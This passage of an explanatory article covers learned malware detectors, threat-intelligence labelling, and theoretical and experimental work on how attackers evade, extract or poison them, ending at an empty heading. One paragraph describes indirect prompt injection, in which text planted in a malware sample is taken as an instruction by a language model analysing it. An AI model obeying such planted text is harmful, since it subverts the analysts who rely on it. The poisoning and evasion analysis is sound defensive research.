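# Predicting new malware with machine learning, and how attackers can manipulate the predictors

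## What a malware signature is, and how learned detectors and threat-intelligence platforms use it

Malware is software that enters a computer without its owner's permission and acts against the owner's interests, for instance by stealing passwords or encrypting documents for ransom. Antivirus companies have long fought it by collecting examples and writing a signature for each, a compact description that their products use to recognise that example when it appears again. Malware therefore spreads freely until somebody finds it, and once the signature is released, the author can change the program slightly to evade it.

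For about two decades, companies and researchers have also trained statistical models on large collections of malicious and harmless files. Such a model, called a learned detector, scores any file, including files that nobody has catalogued. A smaller body of research tries to predict the next version of a malicious program before its author releases it. Both approaches depend on data that malware authors partly control, since they write many of the files the models learn from and can often see how the models respond.

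### Three meanings of "signature"

In the narrowest sense, a signature is a file hash, a short string of digits that a fixed mathematical function computes from every byte of a file. Two different files practically never share a hash by accident, so a hash signature hardly ever flags a harmless file. In ClamAV, an open-source antivirus program, a hash signature is a single line with the hash, the file's size and a name for the malware. *File hash signatures*, a page of ClamAV's manual, warns that such a signature stops matching once a single byte of the file changes. ClamAV also accepts hashes of one section of a Windows program, or of its import table (the list of outside functions that the program calls), and these still match when other parts of the file change.

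A signature can also be a pattern of bytes, or a rule that combines several patterns. Analysts often write such rules in YARA, a small language in which a rule consists of some strings and a condition. The rule below puts together two strings from examples in the YARA manual and requires both:

```
rule TwoStrings
{
    strings:
        $a = { E2 34 A1 C8 23 FB }
        $b = { F4 23 [4-6] 62 B4 }
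    condition:
        $a and $b
}
```

The first string is six exact bytes. The second is two exact bytes, then any four to six bytes, then two more exact bytes. Suppose a malicious file contains both strings, and its author changes one byte of the program's icon. The file's hash is now entirely different, so the hash signature fails. The rule still matches because both strings are still there. If the author had changed a byte inside the first string, the rule would have failed too, unless the analyst had put a wildcard at that position. A good rule therefore uses bytes that the author cannot easily change and that harmless programs do not contain. An analyst with only one or two samples has to guess which bytes those are.

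In its loosest sense, a signature is a feature vector, a list of numbers that describes a file or its behaviour. David and Netanyahu (2017), in *DeepSign*, ran malware in a sandbox, an isolated computer that logs what a program does. They recorded which of 20,000 frequent terms occurred in each log and trained a neural network to compress those yes-or-no values into a "signature" of 30 numbers. Related programs should get similar signatures, so the method does not use exact matching. A classifier using these signatures put 98.6% of unseen samples into the right group. The data consisted of 300 variants from each of six well-known malware groups and no harmless software, so the figure measures how well the method distinguishes kinds of malware, not how many harmless programs it would flag.

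### Families, variants and disguises

A malware family is a group of malicious programs thought to descend from the same code, and a variant is a member that differs from the others in its code or bytes. Variants are common because they take little effort to make. *Survey of Machine Learning Techniques for Malware Analysis* (Ucci, Aniello and Baldoni, 2017) describes them as one of the most effective ways to avoid detection, since the attacker can reuse nearly everything.

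A malware file's family can be uncertain, because family names in large collections mostly come from the labels that antivirus products attach to files, and the products often disagree. For *EMBER2024*, Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) assembled a public dataset of 3.2 million files from late 2023 and 2024 and used a program called ClarAVy to reconcile the products' labels. They found 6,787 families. Twelve of these made up 34% of the malicious files in the training and test sets, while 3,124 families had five files or fewer. A detector can therefore get a respectable average score by recognising a dozen families well, so the average is a poor measure of how well it detects rare ones.

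Polymorphic malware automatically changes its bytes from copy to copy while its function stays the same. *Evolution and Detection of Polymorphic and Metamorphic Malwares* (Sharma and Sahay, 2014) traces how it developed. Early specimens encrypted their main body with a new key for each infection but kept the same decryption routine, so a signature for that routine was enough to detect them. Later ones varied the routine as well. Win95/Memorial had 96 versions of it, few enough for an antivirus company to list them all, but more advanced engines can generate millions. The first known program of this more advanced kind, 1260, dates from 1990. Scanners could still run such a file in an emulator until it decrypted itself, then search the exposed code for a known pattern. "Metamorphic" malware rewrites the body itself, so there is no constant original to expose.

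Packing has a similar effect with less effort. A packer compresses or encrypts a program and adds a small routine that restores it in memory when it runs, so the bytes on disk mostly reflect the packer. Joyce and colleagues labeled 99,235 files in their collection with the name of a packer. Makers of legitimate software also use packers, so a packed file isn't necessarily malicious.

These disguises are why researchers distinguish static from dynamic features. Static features come from the content of a file without running it, and include byte sequences, machine instructions, text and the import table. Dynamic features come from running the file, and include the system functions the program calls, the files it creates and the addresses it contacts. Static analysis is fast, but packing can hide most of the relevant content. Dynamic analysis can reveal what a packed program does, but it is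 slower and captures only what the program happens to do during the run.

### Features, score and threshold

EMBER2024, whose full procedure is public, illustrates how a learned detector works. Its software turns each file into 2,568 numbers. Some are simple properties such as file size. Others record how often each byte value occurs, how random the bytes look, which functions the program imports, and what its digital certificate contains. The software also searches for 76 strings or text patterns and tracks 88 kinds of parsing error or warning, since packed or modified malware often parses badly.

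The vector then goes to a model made of decision trees. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the numbers, and training adds trees one at a time so that each new one corrects some of the errors of those before it. Together the trees produce a score *s* between 0 and 1, which can be read as a degree of suspicion. The operator picks a threshold *t*, and the product flags every file with *s* ≥ *t*.

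Two rates describe the result:

- detection rate = malicious files with *s* ≥ *t*, divided by all malicious files
- false positive rate = harmless files with *s* ≥ *t*, divided by all harmless files

Lowering *t* can raise either rate but never reduce it, so a detection rate is nearly meaningless without its false positive rate. In *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, Košťál and Jureček (2026) give the published figures for the original EMBER model, which was trained on files from 2017. It detected more than 92.99% of malware at a false positive rate below 0.1%, and more than 98.2% at a rate below 1%. The EMBER2024 model detected 94.48% at a rate of 1%, but on different and more varied files, so the lower figure doesn't mean the method got worse.

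The difference between a false-positive limit of 0.1% and one of 1% matters because malware is rare. Joyce and colleagues drew equal numbers of malicious and harmless files for every week of their dataset, which is sensible for training, but real computers encounter far more harmless files. Suppose a company sees 100,000 harmless files and 100 malicious ones in a week, and treat the two limits as exact rates. At 0.1%, the original EMBER model would catch 93 of the malicious files and raise 100 false alarms. At 1%, it would catch 98 and raise 1,000. The looser limit would catch five more malicious files but raise 900 more false alarms, each of which may mean a blocked program or an hour of somebody's work.

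### What "predictive" means

Vendors and researchers use "predictive" to mean several things. Most often they mean that a detector generalises, or correctly classifies files that were absent from its training data. Those files need not be newer than the training data. If a researcher trains on a random part of a collection, many of the "unseen" files will be older than files the model learned from. Joyce and colleagues avoided this by training on the first 52 weeks of their collection and testing on the last 12. A split by date also exposes concept drift, the loss of accuracy as new files come to differ from those in the training data.

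Variant forecasting is more ambitious because the model outputs a description of malware that does not exist yet, such as the probable feature vector of a family's next member. A defender can add this description to the training data in advance. Activity forecasting predicts where malicious activity will occur or how much of it there will be, such as which internet addresses will serve malware next week or how many infections a country will have. It need not describe any file. Success at one of these tasks is no evidence of success at another. For example, a product that blocks most unseen files may be unable to forecast variants.

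The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a taxonomy of attacks, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), that uses "predictive AI" as the counterpart of generative AI. This adds to the confusion because it makes every classifier predictive, including one that only sorts old files.

### From one computer to shared protection

In Microsoft Defender Antivirus, a security program for Windows, the detector on the computer is only the first of several stages, according to Microsoft's documentation. Small models on the computer check a file first. If their results are unclear, the program sends metadata to Microsoft's servers, including the file's hashes, size and publisher, the address it came from, and the process that started it. The servers often respond within milliseconds. If the metadata are not enough to classify the file, the servers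 can request the file itself. By default, the program uploads types that seldom contain personal data, such as executable programs, without asking the user. The servers then scan the file, may run it in a sandbox, and pass the results to larger models.

Microsoft's *Detonating a bad rabbit* (2017) follows one real file along this path. Microsoft chose the case to show its product at work, but the scores and times show the mechanism unusually clearly. At 11:17 on 24 October 2017, a user in St Petersburg downloaded what looked like an Adobe Flash update but was Bad Rabbit, a new piece of ransomware. The program on the computer and the metadata models both flagged the file as suspicious, but not strongly enough to block it. Defender locked the file and uploaded it. Within seconds, a neural network on the servers gave an 81.6% probability that it was malware. The default threshold for blocking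 was 90%, so Defender let the file run.

Eight more people in Russia, Ukraine, Bulgaria and Israel fell victim while the servers ran the file in a sandbox. A second network, which also used the dynamic features from that run, rated the file 90.7% likely to be malware, just above the threshold for blocking it. When a tenth customer downloaded the file at 11:31, fourteen minutes after the first, Defender blocked it. From then on, the servers could block the file by its hash alone for everyone with cloud protection.

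Microsoft points out that a more aggressive setting could have protected a customer from this file based on the first score. But Microsoft does not report in the post how many harmless programs score between 80% and 90%, so readers can't tell whether a lower threshold would have been better overall. The fast protection for all other customers relied on a hash, the most brittle kind of signature. A copy with one changed byte would have had a different hash and gone back through the models, where a score of 90.7% left little margin.

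Threat-intelligence platforms spread protection beyond one company. They collect, label, link and distribute data about malicious files, addresses and actors. The best-known platform is VirusTotal. VirusTotal's *How it works* explains that anyone can upload a file, and that over 70 antivirus scanners and blocklist services inspect submissions. The uploader sees each scanner's verdict and label. The participating companies also see the results and use them to improve their products, and paying customers may get the file itself.

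The same verdicts then become training labels. Joyce and colleagues took files on the day of their first submission to VirusTotal and collected the scanners' later verdicts. They labelled a file malicious if at least five products without known business ties detected it, and harmless if no product did so after a re-scan at least 30 days later. They discarded all other files. Waiting helps because verdicts can change, and the collection includes 6,315 malicious files that no product detected at first. But a malicious file that every product still misses after a month is labelled harmless, and a model trained on these labels learns to repeat the error. Discarding the doubtful files also makes the collection easier to classify than the files a detector receives in practice. When a company retrains its detector on newly labelled files and ships the update, a file from one computer helps protect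 every computer that receives it.

### Where an attacker can take part

Malware authors have an opening at each of these stages, either to supply data or to watch for an answer.

| Stage | What an attacker can supply | What an attacker can observe |
|---|---|---|
| Scan on one computer | The file, its name, the site that offers it | On a test machine, whether the product blocks the file |
| Metadata query | Hashes, size, claimed publisher | Whether the file opens, and after what delay |
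| Upload and sandbox run | The whole file and its behaviour during the run | Contact with the attacker's server, if the sandbox permits it |
| Shared platform | Any file, plus comments and votes | Each scanner's verdict and label |
| Labelling | Files that imitate another family or a harmless program | Published family names |
| Rule writing and retraining | Files that enter the collection, reports of false alarms | A different verdict after an update |

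Some of these openings exist because defenders need the public's help. ClamAV, for example, invites people to submit malware that it misses and report harmless files that it flags. Attackers also usually have to reveal something to observe a detector's verdicts. Testing a new file on VirusTotal shares it with the companies whose products it has to evade. VirusTotal's *Private Scanning* keeps files from third parties but omits the antivirus verdicts, which an attacker would most want. Attackers who want both privacy and verdicts can turn to counter-antivirus services, criminal businesses that test malware against security products without sharing the files with the products' makers.

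The NIST taxonomy names the ways attackers exploit these weaknesses. In evasion, the attacker modifies a file after the model has been trained so that the model misclassifies it. Modified malware must also still run and do its work, a constraint that attacks on image classifiers do not face. In model extraction, the attacker learns details of a model's architecture or parameters, usually by sending it queries. A rough copy is enough for a malware author, who can test files against it privately any number of times before the real attempt. The difficulty depends on what the target system returns. Some systems return a score, which shows whether a change helped a little, while others return only a verdict.

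Prompt injection is an attack on language models, which security companies now use to read and summarise suspicious files. These models receive trusted instructions and untrusted material in one stream of text, so they may treat a sentence planted in the material as an instruction. Vassilev and colleagues call the attack indirect when the text arrives through a resource that the model consults, as text inside a malware sample does.

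Poisoning happens during training. The attacker inserts or alters training samples, with or without control over their labels, and the model learns something false. The first poisoning attacks that Vassilev and colleagues list date from 2006 and targeted the automatic generation of signatures for worms, programs that spread by themselves across networks. According to David and Netanyahu, one signature generator of that period, Autograph, used the most frequent byte sequence in traffic from a suspicious source as its signature. The sender of that traffic could therefore influence the signature.

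## What theory proves about learning signatures from samples an attacker controls

A proof can sometimes show whether a weakness like Autograph's is specific to one design or shared by all possible designs. The oldest result of this kind covers detectors in general, whether they learn or not.

### Why no program can detect every virus

*Cure of Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1984) proved that no program can inspect every other program and correctly decide whether it is a virus, meaning a program that infects other programs. Suppose a perfect detector D existed. Somebody could then write a program that runs D on its own code and infects other programs only if D outputs "not a virus". This program infects nothing if D outputs "virus" and infects other programs if D outputs "not a virus", so D is wrong in both cases and a perfect detector cannot exist.

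Cohen used the same argument to show that no program can always tell whether two variants of a virus do the same thing. If such a program existed, two variants could each run it on the pair and behave differently only if it found them equivalent, so its answer would be wrong either way. *Metamorphism* (2026), a mathematical treatment, separates detection from the related question of whether a machine can decide if one piece of code evolved from another. Analysts make that judgment about ancestry when they assign a file to a family.

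*On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* (Evans, 2017) proves Cohen's first result in a different way. The proof takes any program P, diverts its file changes to temporary copies so that P can't infect anything, and adds an infection routine to its end. The combined program is a virus exactly when P finishes running. A perfect virus detector would therefore reveal whether any given program ever finishes, and Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can do that. The same argument works for almost any other behaviour one might want to detect.

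The theorem rules out only a detector that is correct on every possible input, and as Evans points out, one that is right nearly all the time remains possible. Real computers also have finite memory, so in principle one could simulate a program until it stops or repeats a state, although a machine with only 16 kilobytes already has 2^131,072 possible states. The theorem also doesn't rule out confining a suspicious program while it runs. Cohen noted that for any particular virus there is a scheme that detects it, although for any particular scheme there is also a virus that evades it. He suggested tolerating some false positives and false negatives and reporting whatever exceeds a threshold, which is essentially what a learned detector does.

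Undecidability is thus a poor argument against learned detectors, though people sometimes use it as one. It doesn't establish how often a detector will be wrong. Deriving an error rate requires a model of how the detector learns and what the attacker can do, and researchers first developed such a model for worms.

### Polygraph and the bytes a worm cannot change

Analysts took hours or days to write a signature, and worms spread faster than that. Autograph and similar systems generated signatures automatically by searching suspicious traffic for one long string of bytes common to all of it, but a polymorphic worm defeats them because it has no such string. *Polygraph* (Newsome, Karp and Song, 2005) relied instead on the bytes that even a polymorphic worm cannot vary. A worm enters a server by exploiting a flaw in the server's software, and the flaw determines part of the message the worm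 must send. Some bytes, such as the keywords of the web protocol, steer the server to the faulty code. Others overwrite an address in memory so that the server jumps to a location the attacker chose, and often only a few addresses will work. Newsome and colleagues examined more than fifteen flaws and found that nearly all of them required the attacker to include some fixed bytes.

These strings are short, and each also occurs in harmless traffic, so Polygraph combined them. Its simplest signature was a conjunction, a rule that requires every string on a list to be present, like the YARA rule in the previous section. To learn one, Polygraph collected suspicious messages, extracted the strings of at least two bytes that occurred in all of them, and used those strings as the signature.

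The tests used worms built from real exploits, with random values in every byte that could vary. For an attack on the Apache web server, the longest common string was ordinary protocol text and matched 92.5% of harmless requests. The best single string matched 0.008%, or about ten false alarms in a test set of 125,301 requests. The conjunction, which required several strings to be present, matched 0.0024% (about three false alarms), and a version that also required them in a fixed order matched 0.0008% (about one). None of these signatures missed a copy of the worm.

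Three samples were enough to learn the signature. With two, the signature also required strings that the samples shared by coincidence, so it missed all the other copies. The learner cannot tell a necessary string from a coincidental one until it gets a sample that lacks the coincidental one. The coincidental strings in these tests were random, but an attacker can plant such strings deliberately.

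Newsome and colleagues also acknowledged a limit to their argument. A virus, as they define it, is a file that a user or another program runs. It doesn't have to exploit a flaw to start, so its author may be able to disguise every byte. Most malware in today's training collections is closer to a virus in this sense than to a worm.

### Red herrings

A year later the same three researchers attacked their own system in *Paragraph* (Newsome, Karp and Song, 2006). They gave the learner perfect labels, so every sample it treats as a worm is one. Attackers who can also insert mislabelled samples have further options. Here the attacker can only add spurious features, which are strings the worm does not need, and the simplest attack adds them at random. Let *a* be the number of spurious features, *p* the chance that a given copy of the worm carries each one, and *s* the number of copies the learner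 has trained on.

A spurious feature gets into the signature only if all *s* training samples carry it, which has probability p^s. On average, then, the signature contains a·p^s spurious features. A new copy matches the signature only if it carries all of them, which has probability p^(a·p^s). The expected miss rate, the share of new copies that the signature fails to match, is what remains:

```
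F(s) = 1 - p^(a·p^s)
```

With a = 400 spurious features, each appearing in a copy with probability p = 0.995, about 242 remain in the signature after s = 100 samples, because p^s is 0.606. A new copy has all 242 with probability 0.995^242, or about 0.30, so the signature misses 70% of copies. After 500 samples, about 33 spurious features remain and the miss rate is still 15%. The derivation treats the number of surviving features as equal to its average. Averaging over the distribution of that number instead gives a miss rate of 1 - (1 - (1-p)·p^s)^a, which is also 70.3% at 100 samples, so the approximation makes little difference here.

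The attacker has to choose *p* with a particular stage of learning in mind. If *p* is low, new copies often lack a required feature, but the learner soon discards the spurious ones. A high *p* keeps them in the signature for longer, at the price of fewer misses early on. The miss rate at a given *s* is greatest when p = e^(-1/s). The formula gives these values for 400 features:

| Chance *p* of carrying each feature | Missed after 10 samples | After 100 | After 500 |
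|---|---|---|---|
| 0.900 | nearly 100% | 0.1% | nearly 0% |
| 0.995 | 85% | 70% | 15% |
| 0.999 | 33% | 30% | 22% |

Newsome and colleagues also built the attack. They used a real exploit for a small web server. The exploit already needed 800 bytes of padding, and they filled that space with 400 two-byte features, so the worm did not grow. They trained Polygraph on the result and tested each signature on 1,000 fresh copies of the worm. The measured miss rates followed the formula.

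In a second version of the attack, every copy at first carries all 400 features, so the signature includes them all. The attacker then leaves one feature out, and the signature misses every new copy until the learner sees one and publishes an update. The attacker then leaves out the next feature, and so on. The miss rate stays at 100% for 400 samples and then falls to zero. The attacker must notice when an update appears, but the timing doesn't have to be exact, because dropping a feature too early wastes that feature and dropping it late does the attack almost no harm. The worm spreads freely for at least 400 times as long as the defender takes to make and distribute one signature, which is more than six and a half hours if each signature takes a minute.

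To measure how much such delays help an attacker, the researchers modelled a worm that scans internet addresses at random. The model had a million vulnerable hosts and a learner that watched 1,000 addresses and updated every signature instantly. They assumed that the learner needed five samples without red herrings, and the worm had reached 4,990 hosts, about 0.5%, by the time the learner collected them. The worm reached 33% of hosts with the second version of the attack and 30.5% with the random version at p = 0.999.

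An unfiltered worm has about a one in 1,000 chance of hitting each vulnerable host between one sample reaching the learner and the next. It therefore hits 1 - 0.999^5, or about 0.5%, of those hosts by the time the learner has five samples, and 1 - 0.999^400, or about 33%, by the time it has 400. A learner watching 10,000 addresses would have held the same attack to about 4%, so the jump from 0.5% to 33% depends on how few addresses the defender watches as well as on the attacker's trick.

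Other learners resisted red herrings better. Hamsa, a successor to Polygraph, stops adding strings once its signature causes few enough false alarms. It missed 5% of worm copies, compared with 70% for Polygraph. Polygraph could also learn a Bayes signature, which gives each string a score and flags a message whose total exceeds a threshold. Extra strings only raise a worm's score, so leaving some out doesn't help the attacker evade detection as long as the learner sets the threshold by the signature's false alarms on harmless traffic.

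But Newsome and colleagues found an attack on this learner too. The attacker picks strings that occur together in a small share of harmless messages and puts only some of them in each copy of the worm. The learner counts all of them as evidence of the worm, so harmless messages that contain the full set score higher than the worm does. Because no threshold separates the two, the defender must either block legitimate traffic or let every copy through, and more samples do not help.

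### How many mistakes an attacker can force

*Limits of Learning-Based Signature Generation with Adversaries* (Venkataraman, Blum and Song, 2008) proved limits for all learners that extract patterns from samples. The paper models learning as a game of many rounds. In each round, the learner receives a string of bytes, classifies it as malicious or harmless, and is then told the right answer. The true signature is a conjunction of *n* critical tokens, the strings that the exploit requires. The learner is scored by the number of mistakes it makes before it knows these tokens.

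An attacker can exploit reflecting sets to mislead the learner. A critical token's reflecting set contains every token that looks at least as likely to belong in the signature as the critical token itself, given the statistics the learner uses. A learner that only checks whether a token is rare in normal traffic has large reflecting sets, because rare strings are easy to invent. Also checking whether pairs of tokens are rare makes the sets smaller. If there are *n* critical tokens and each set contains *r* tokens, there are r^n possible signatures, and nothing in the learner's data favours the true one.

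An attacker can then force any deterministic learner to make at least n·log r mistakes, with the logarithm to base 2. The attacker sends a message containing half of one critical token's reflecting set and all the tokens of the other sets. Whether the message is malicious depends on which half the critical token is in, and the learner cannot determine this. In the worst case, the learner misclassifies the message and eliminates only half of the candidates. This can happen log r times for each of the *n* critical tokens. The n·log r limit is nearly exact, because Winnow, an older learning algorithm, has an upper bound of n·(log r + log n) mistakes.

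Learners that must avoid one kind of error do much worse. If a learner may never flag a harmless message, it must require every token that could still be critical. The attacker drops one decoy at a time, and each drop makes the learner miss another attack, up to n·(r-1). This is the second red herring attack, and the theorem shows that no learner under that constraint can avoid it. If the learner may never miss an attack, it must flag any message that contains one token from each set, so the attacker can cause a false alarm with every wrong combination.

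Venkataraman and colleagues give the formulas below. The last column shows their values for a signature of five tokens, each with a reflecting set of 1,000.

| Constraint on the learner | Mistakes an attacker can force | With n = 5, r = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | n·log r | about 50 |
| None, but the learner may randomise | half of n·log r, on average | about 25 |
| No false positives | n·(r-1) | 4,995 missed attacks |
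| No false negatives | r^n - 1 | about 10^15 false alarms |

For antivirus products, the gap between 50 and 4,995 matters most, because vendors keep false alarms rare and the theorem shows that this can mean missing more attacks. Tolerating a few false alarms reduces the number of misses, but in this example an attacker can still force a learner allowed fewer than four false alarms to miss 999 attacks, about twenty times the 50 mistakes of an unconstrained learner. The theorem is about the number of false alarms, while vendors work with rates, so it does not directly show how many more attacks a product would miss under a false alarm limit of 0.1%.

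These worst-case results show that a damaging sequence of samples exists, but an attacker still has to find it. To do so, the attacker must know which features the learner uses, but not how its operators have tuned it. The attacker also needs real reflecting sets, which are easy to find when features are raw strings and harder to find when they describe what a program does. According to the paper's abstract, the limits extend to other generators that rely on properties the attacker can manipulate. A modern detector built from decision trees, such as the EMBER2024 model, uses many such features, but the formula for conjunctions doesn't give the number of mistakes an attacker could force it to make.

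### When learning succeeds, and what a malware author can break

All the limits so far are finite, except in the attack on the Bayes learner. If an attacker can force at most 50 mistakes, the learner makes no more after the fiftieth, however many messages follow. Venkataraman and colleagues attribute this to three assumptions: every mistake gives the learner information, the learner is allowed to change, and the attacker is not allowed to change the true signature. If any of these assumptions fails, the learner may never converge. The researchers also assume that every sample is labeled correctly.

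The server flaw that a worm exploits keeps the worm's true signature fixed, at least until its writer switches to a different flaw. The writer of an ordinary malicious file has no such constraint. As the Polygraph paper conceded, that writer can vary every byte, and can also rewrite the whole program. Some of the file's behaviour must stay constant for it to do its work, but no theorem guarantees that a detector's features capture that behaviour.

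Correct labels are also realistic for worms, because a defender can run a vulnerable server under close monitoring and label as malicious only the messages that take it over. Labels for malware files, however, mostly come from antivirus products, and malware authors can test their files against those products. A file that every product misses goes into the training data as harmless, which also undermines the rule that mistakes are informative.

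The limits shrink when malicious traffic has little in common with normal traffic. Venkataraman and colleagues measure this by the overlap ratio *d*, the share of the true signature's tokens that appear together in normal traffic. For learners that add up weighted features, the attacker can then force only log r mistakes, where the logarithm has base 1/d. With r = 1,000, that is about 31 mistakes when d = 0.8, about 10 when d = 0.5 and 3 when d = 0.1. The exploit determines a worm's overlap, but someone writing a malicious file can increase the overlap, for instance by using a packer that legitimate companies also use.

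The bounds do not apply to a defender who ignores the attacker's choice of bytes. *Towards Automatic Generation of Vulnerability-Based Signatures* (Brumley, Newsome and colleagues, 2006) derives signatures by analysing which inputs trigger a flaw in a program, and uses a sample exploit only to locate the flaw. The ideal signature of this kind matches all the inputs that exploit the flaw and no others, so red herrings in the sample cannot affect it. The method does not help against a malicious file that a user opens willingly, because there is no flaw to analyse.

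### Learning speed against spreading speed

A count of mistakes leaves open how much damage each one does. A worm that infects ten machines while the learner makes 50 mistakes is a nuisance, and one that infects a million is a disaster. Valizadeh and van Dijk (2019), in *On the Convergence Rates of Learning-based Signature Generation Schemes*, put the two speeds into one model. An infected machine scans η addresses an hour. Of the *n* addresses in the network (a different *n* from the one above), *k* are vulnerable, and the defender captures each malicious message with probability λ. After *l* captured samples, the filter still lets through the fraction

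```
1 - f(l) = (A / (A + l))^α
```

Here *A* measures how slowly learning starts, and the exponent α measures how fast it proceeds afterwards. With *A* = 1,000 and 9,000 samples, 10% of the worm's messages get through if α = 1, and 1% if α = 2. A large *A* and a small α represent a polymorphic worm, for which good signatures are hard to find.

Both new infections and new samples increase in proportion to the number of machines already infected. Dividing one rate by the other removes time from the problem and gives the number of new infections per captured sample:

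```
(k / (λ·n)) · (A / (A + l))^α
```

The total number of infections is the sum of this over all samples. When α is 1 or less, the sum grows without limit, so in the model the worm never stops. When α is greater than 1, the sum converges, and the number of infected machines never exceeds

```
1 + (A / ((α - 1)·λ)) · (k / n)
```

The bound does not depend on the scan rate η. A faster worm infects more machines per hour, but the defender also collects more samples per hour, and the two effects cancel. As an illustration, Valizadeh and van Dijk used the parameters of the Code Red worm, with 350,000 vulnerable machines among all 2^32 internet addresses, together with A = 1,000 and λ = 0.001. The bound is then 83 infected machines for α = 2 and 42 for α = 3, and their numerical solutions were about 80 and 42.

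These reassuring numbers depend heavily on λ. Capturing one message in 1,000 across the whole internet is equivalent to monitoring about 4.3 million addresses. With only the 1,000 monitored addresses of the 2006 simulation, the same formula with α = 2 gives a bound of 350,001, which is uninformative because it exceeds the number of vulnerable machines. Containment requires α > 1, but whether the outbreak stays small depends mostly on how much of the traffic the defender sees. The model also favors the defender by assuming that new signatures reach every part of the network without delay.

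Valizadeh and van Dijk deliberately left out an attacker who misleads the learner, saying that nobody had yet observed such attacks on signature generators in the wild. Their equations give a rough estimate of what such an attacker would gain. Each sample that arrives while the filter is useless adds k/(λ·n) infections, or 0.08 with their numbers, so 400 red herrings would add about 33 infections. With 1,000 monitored addresses, each such sample would add 350.

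An attacker who switches to a new exploit forces the defender to start again from zero samples, a possibility the paper mentions as an extension. If each exploit works on equally many machines, each adds at most another 82 infections when α = 2. Ten exploits would cause at most a little over 800, so in this model the attacker's gain rises only in proportion to the number of exploits. The equations do not include the cost of exploits, which limits how many an attacker can use.

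### Learners that may decline to answer

More recent theory lets the learner abstain. A learner in the 2008 game could flag a message only if it contains every token that could still be critical, pass it only if it lacks every token in some reflecting set, and otherwise abstain. It would never make a mistake, because it would answer only when all the remaining candidate signatures agree. Red herrings could only make it abstain. In practice, abstaining would mean holding a file for slower analysis, as Microsoft's product did with Bad Rabbit before letting it run.

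Abstaining on everything would be useless, so this work counts two errors: wrong answers on any sample, and abstentions on samples the attacker did not inject. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025) bounds both errors when the injected samples have correct labels, and also treats data with some noisy labels. *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (2026) determines how far a learner can reduce one error by allowing more of the other. When the attacker fixes the injections in advance, the paper's upper and lower bounds match over the full range of the trade-off. They cover rules of any given VC dimension, a measure of complexity equal to the largest number of samples that the rules can label in every possible way. If the attacker chooses injections in response to the learner, the bounds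 are somewhat looser. A similar guarantee holds even when the learner never receives the correct labels for samples it abstained on, as happens when nobody analyses the files a detector sets aside.

The guarantees for injections fixed in advance require a fixed true rule and exchangeable clean samples, meaning that every order of arrival is equally likely. An attacker may even choose the clean samples, provided that they then arrive in random order. The 2008 game also required a fixed true signature, but it let the attacker choose the order of the samples. Malware files do not arrive in random order, because malware writers release new versions after old ones and in response to what detectors have learned. The files that arrive last may therefore resemble nothing that came before.

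## Experiments that try to predict malware variants before they appear

Because malware writers reuse so much code, a family's past versions may help predict its next one. Few researchers have tried to use them to describe files that don't exist yet. Charles River Analytics, a research company in Cambridge, Massachusetts, made the most direct attempt, after first working on an easier problem.

### Whether a family will grow

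DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, ran a programme called Cyber Genome to develop tools for tracing how malware files are related. *Artificial Intelligence Based Malware Analysis* (Pfeffer, Ruttenberg and colleagues, 2017) describes MAAGI, a system built with the programme's funding. MAAGI disassembles malware, groups similar files into families and estimates which file descends from which. Its prediction tool takes the first known file of a new family and estimates seven things about the family's future, such as its eventual size and how much it will change. The tool uses a single file because most of the damage is done by the time a family is large.

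The published experiment tests the simplest of these predictions, whether the family will ever have a second member. DARPA supplied more than a million files, and the researchers selected about 100,000 that were not packed and had a known date of first appearance on VirusTotal. They extracted features from each family's first file, such as the number of code blocks and imported functions, how many of these were rare, whether the compilation date was plausible, and how closely the file resembled existing families. They trained on families that had appeared by the time 70% of the files had arrived, and tested on later ones. They judged rarity by what was known when each file appeared, so that later information would not leak into the features.

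Most families in the data never grew, so a rule that always predicts "no growth" is right more than half the time. Single models, including neural networks, support vector machines and random forests, did only slightly better than this rule. Pfeffer and colleagues then trained a second layer of models on the first layer's outputs. This improved every measure, most of all recall, the share of growing families that the tool identifies.

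Comparing the tool with the constant rule makes its recall look more impressive than it is, because a rule that never predicts growth has a recall of zero by definition. The improvement over the single models is more informative. It is also somewhat unclear what the tool predicts, because a family here is a cluster that MAAGI made from unpacked files, and a family whose later members were all packed would count as one that never grew. Even a perfect growth forecast would not detect malware, but it could help analysts choose which new file to examine first.

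### From a family's history to its next vector

In *Predicting Signatures of Future Malware Variants*, Howard, Pfeffer and colleagues (2017) predicted what the next member of a malware family would look like. They compared the method to a vaccine because the detector trains on the predicted variant before the real one arrives. Their company's patent, *Cyber vaccine and predictive-malware-defense methods and systems* (Howard, Pfeffer and colleagues, 2020), describes the method most fully. Both documents use "signature" to mean a feature vector.

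The method starts by extracting features from each file. Some are text strings and calls to system functions, which an author can change easily. The main ones come from a tool called BinJuice, which works out what each block of code computes and ignores the particular instructions that do it. For instance, a program can set a value to zero by storing a zero or by subtracting the value from itself, and a description of the result is the same in both cases. The method treats each procedure in the program as a set of such blocks and measures the similarity of two procedures by the share of blocks they have in common:

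```
J(A, B) = (blocks in both A and B) / (blocks in A or B)
```

If two procedures have four blocks each and share three of them, there are five different blocks and the similarity is 3/5, or 0.6. Calculating this for every pair would take too long, so the system estimates it with MinHash. A set of random functions each pick one block to represent a procedure, and the share of functions that pick the same block for both procedures approximates their similarity. The final features combine representative blocks from procedures that call one another, so they reflect the calls between procedures as well as the blocks within them.

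There are tens of thousands of these features. Singular value decomposition, a standard technique that finds the combinations of features accounting for most of the variation, reduces them to 500 numbers per file. MAAGI then clusters files with similar numbers into families. It orders the files within each family using the compilation date, which malware authors can forge, and the date VirusTotal first received the file.

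The next step is the prediction itself. A neural network receives the vectors of the three most recent family members and a vector that summarises the whole family, and it outputs a vector for the next member:

```
predicted s(k+1) = f( s(k), s(k-1), s(k-2), family summary )
```

If a family has fewer than three members, zeros fill the empty places. For training, the researchers cut known family histories at some point in time so that the network could learn from what came next. The network was small, with two hidden layers of 50 units.

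Finally, the system labels the predicted vectors malicious and adds them to the training set of SESAME, the company's learned detector. SESAME classifies a new file by finding the most similar files in its training set. It would miss a variant that has changed so much that its nearest neighbours are all harmless programs, but it can flag the variant if a predicted vector lies closer. The predicted vectors don't represent existing files, so nobody has to build or run malware to create them. However, a prediction affects detection only if a real file later resembles it.

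### Eleven extra detections

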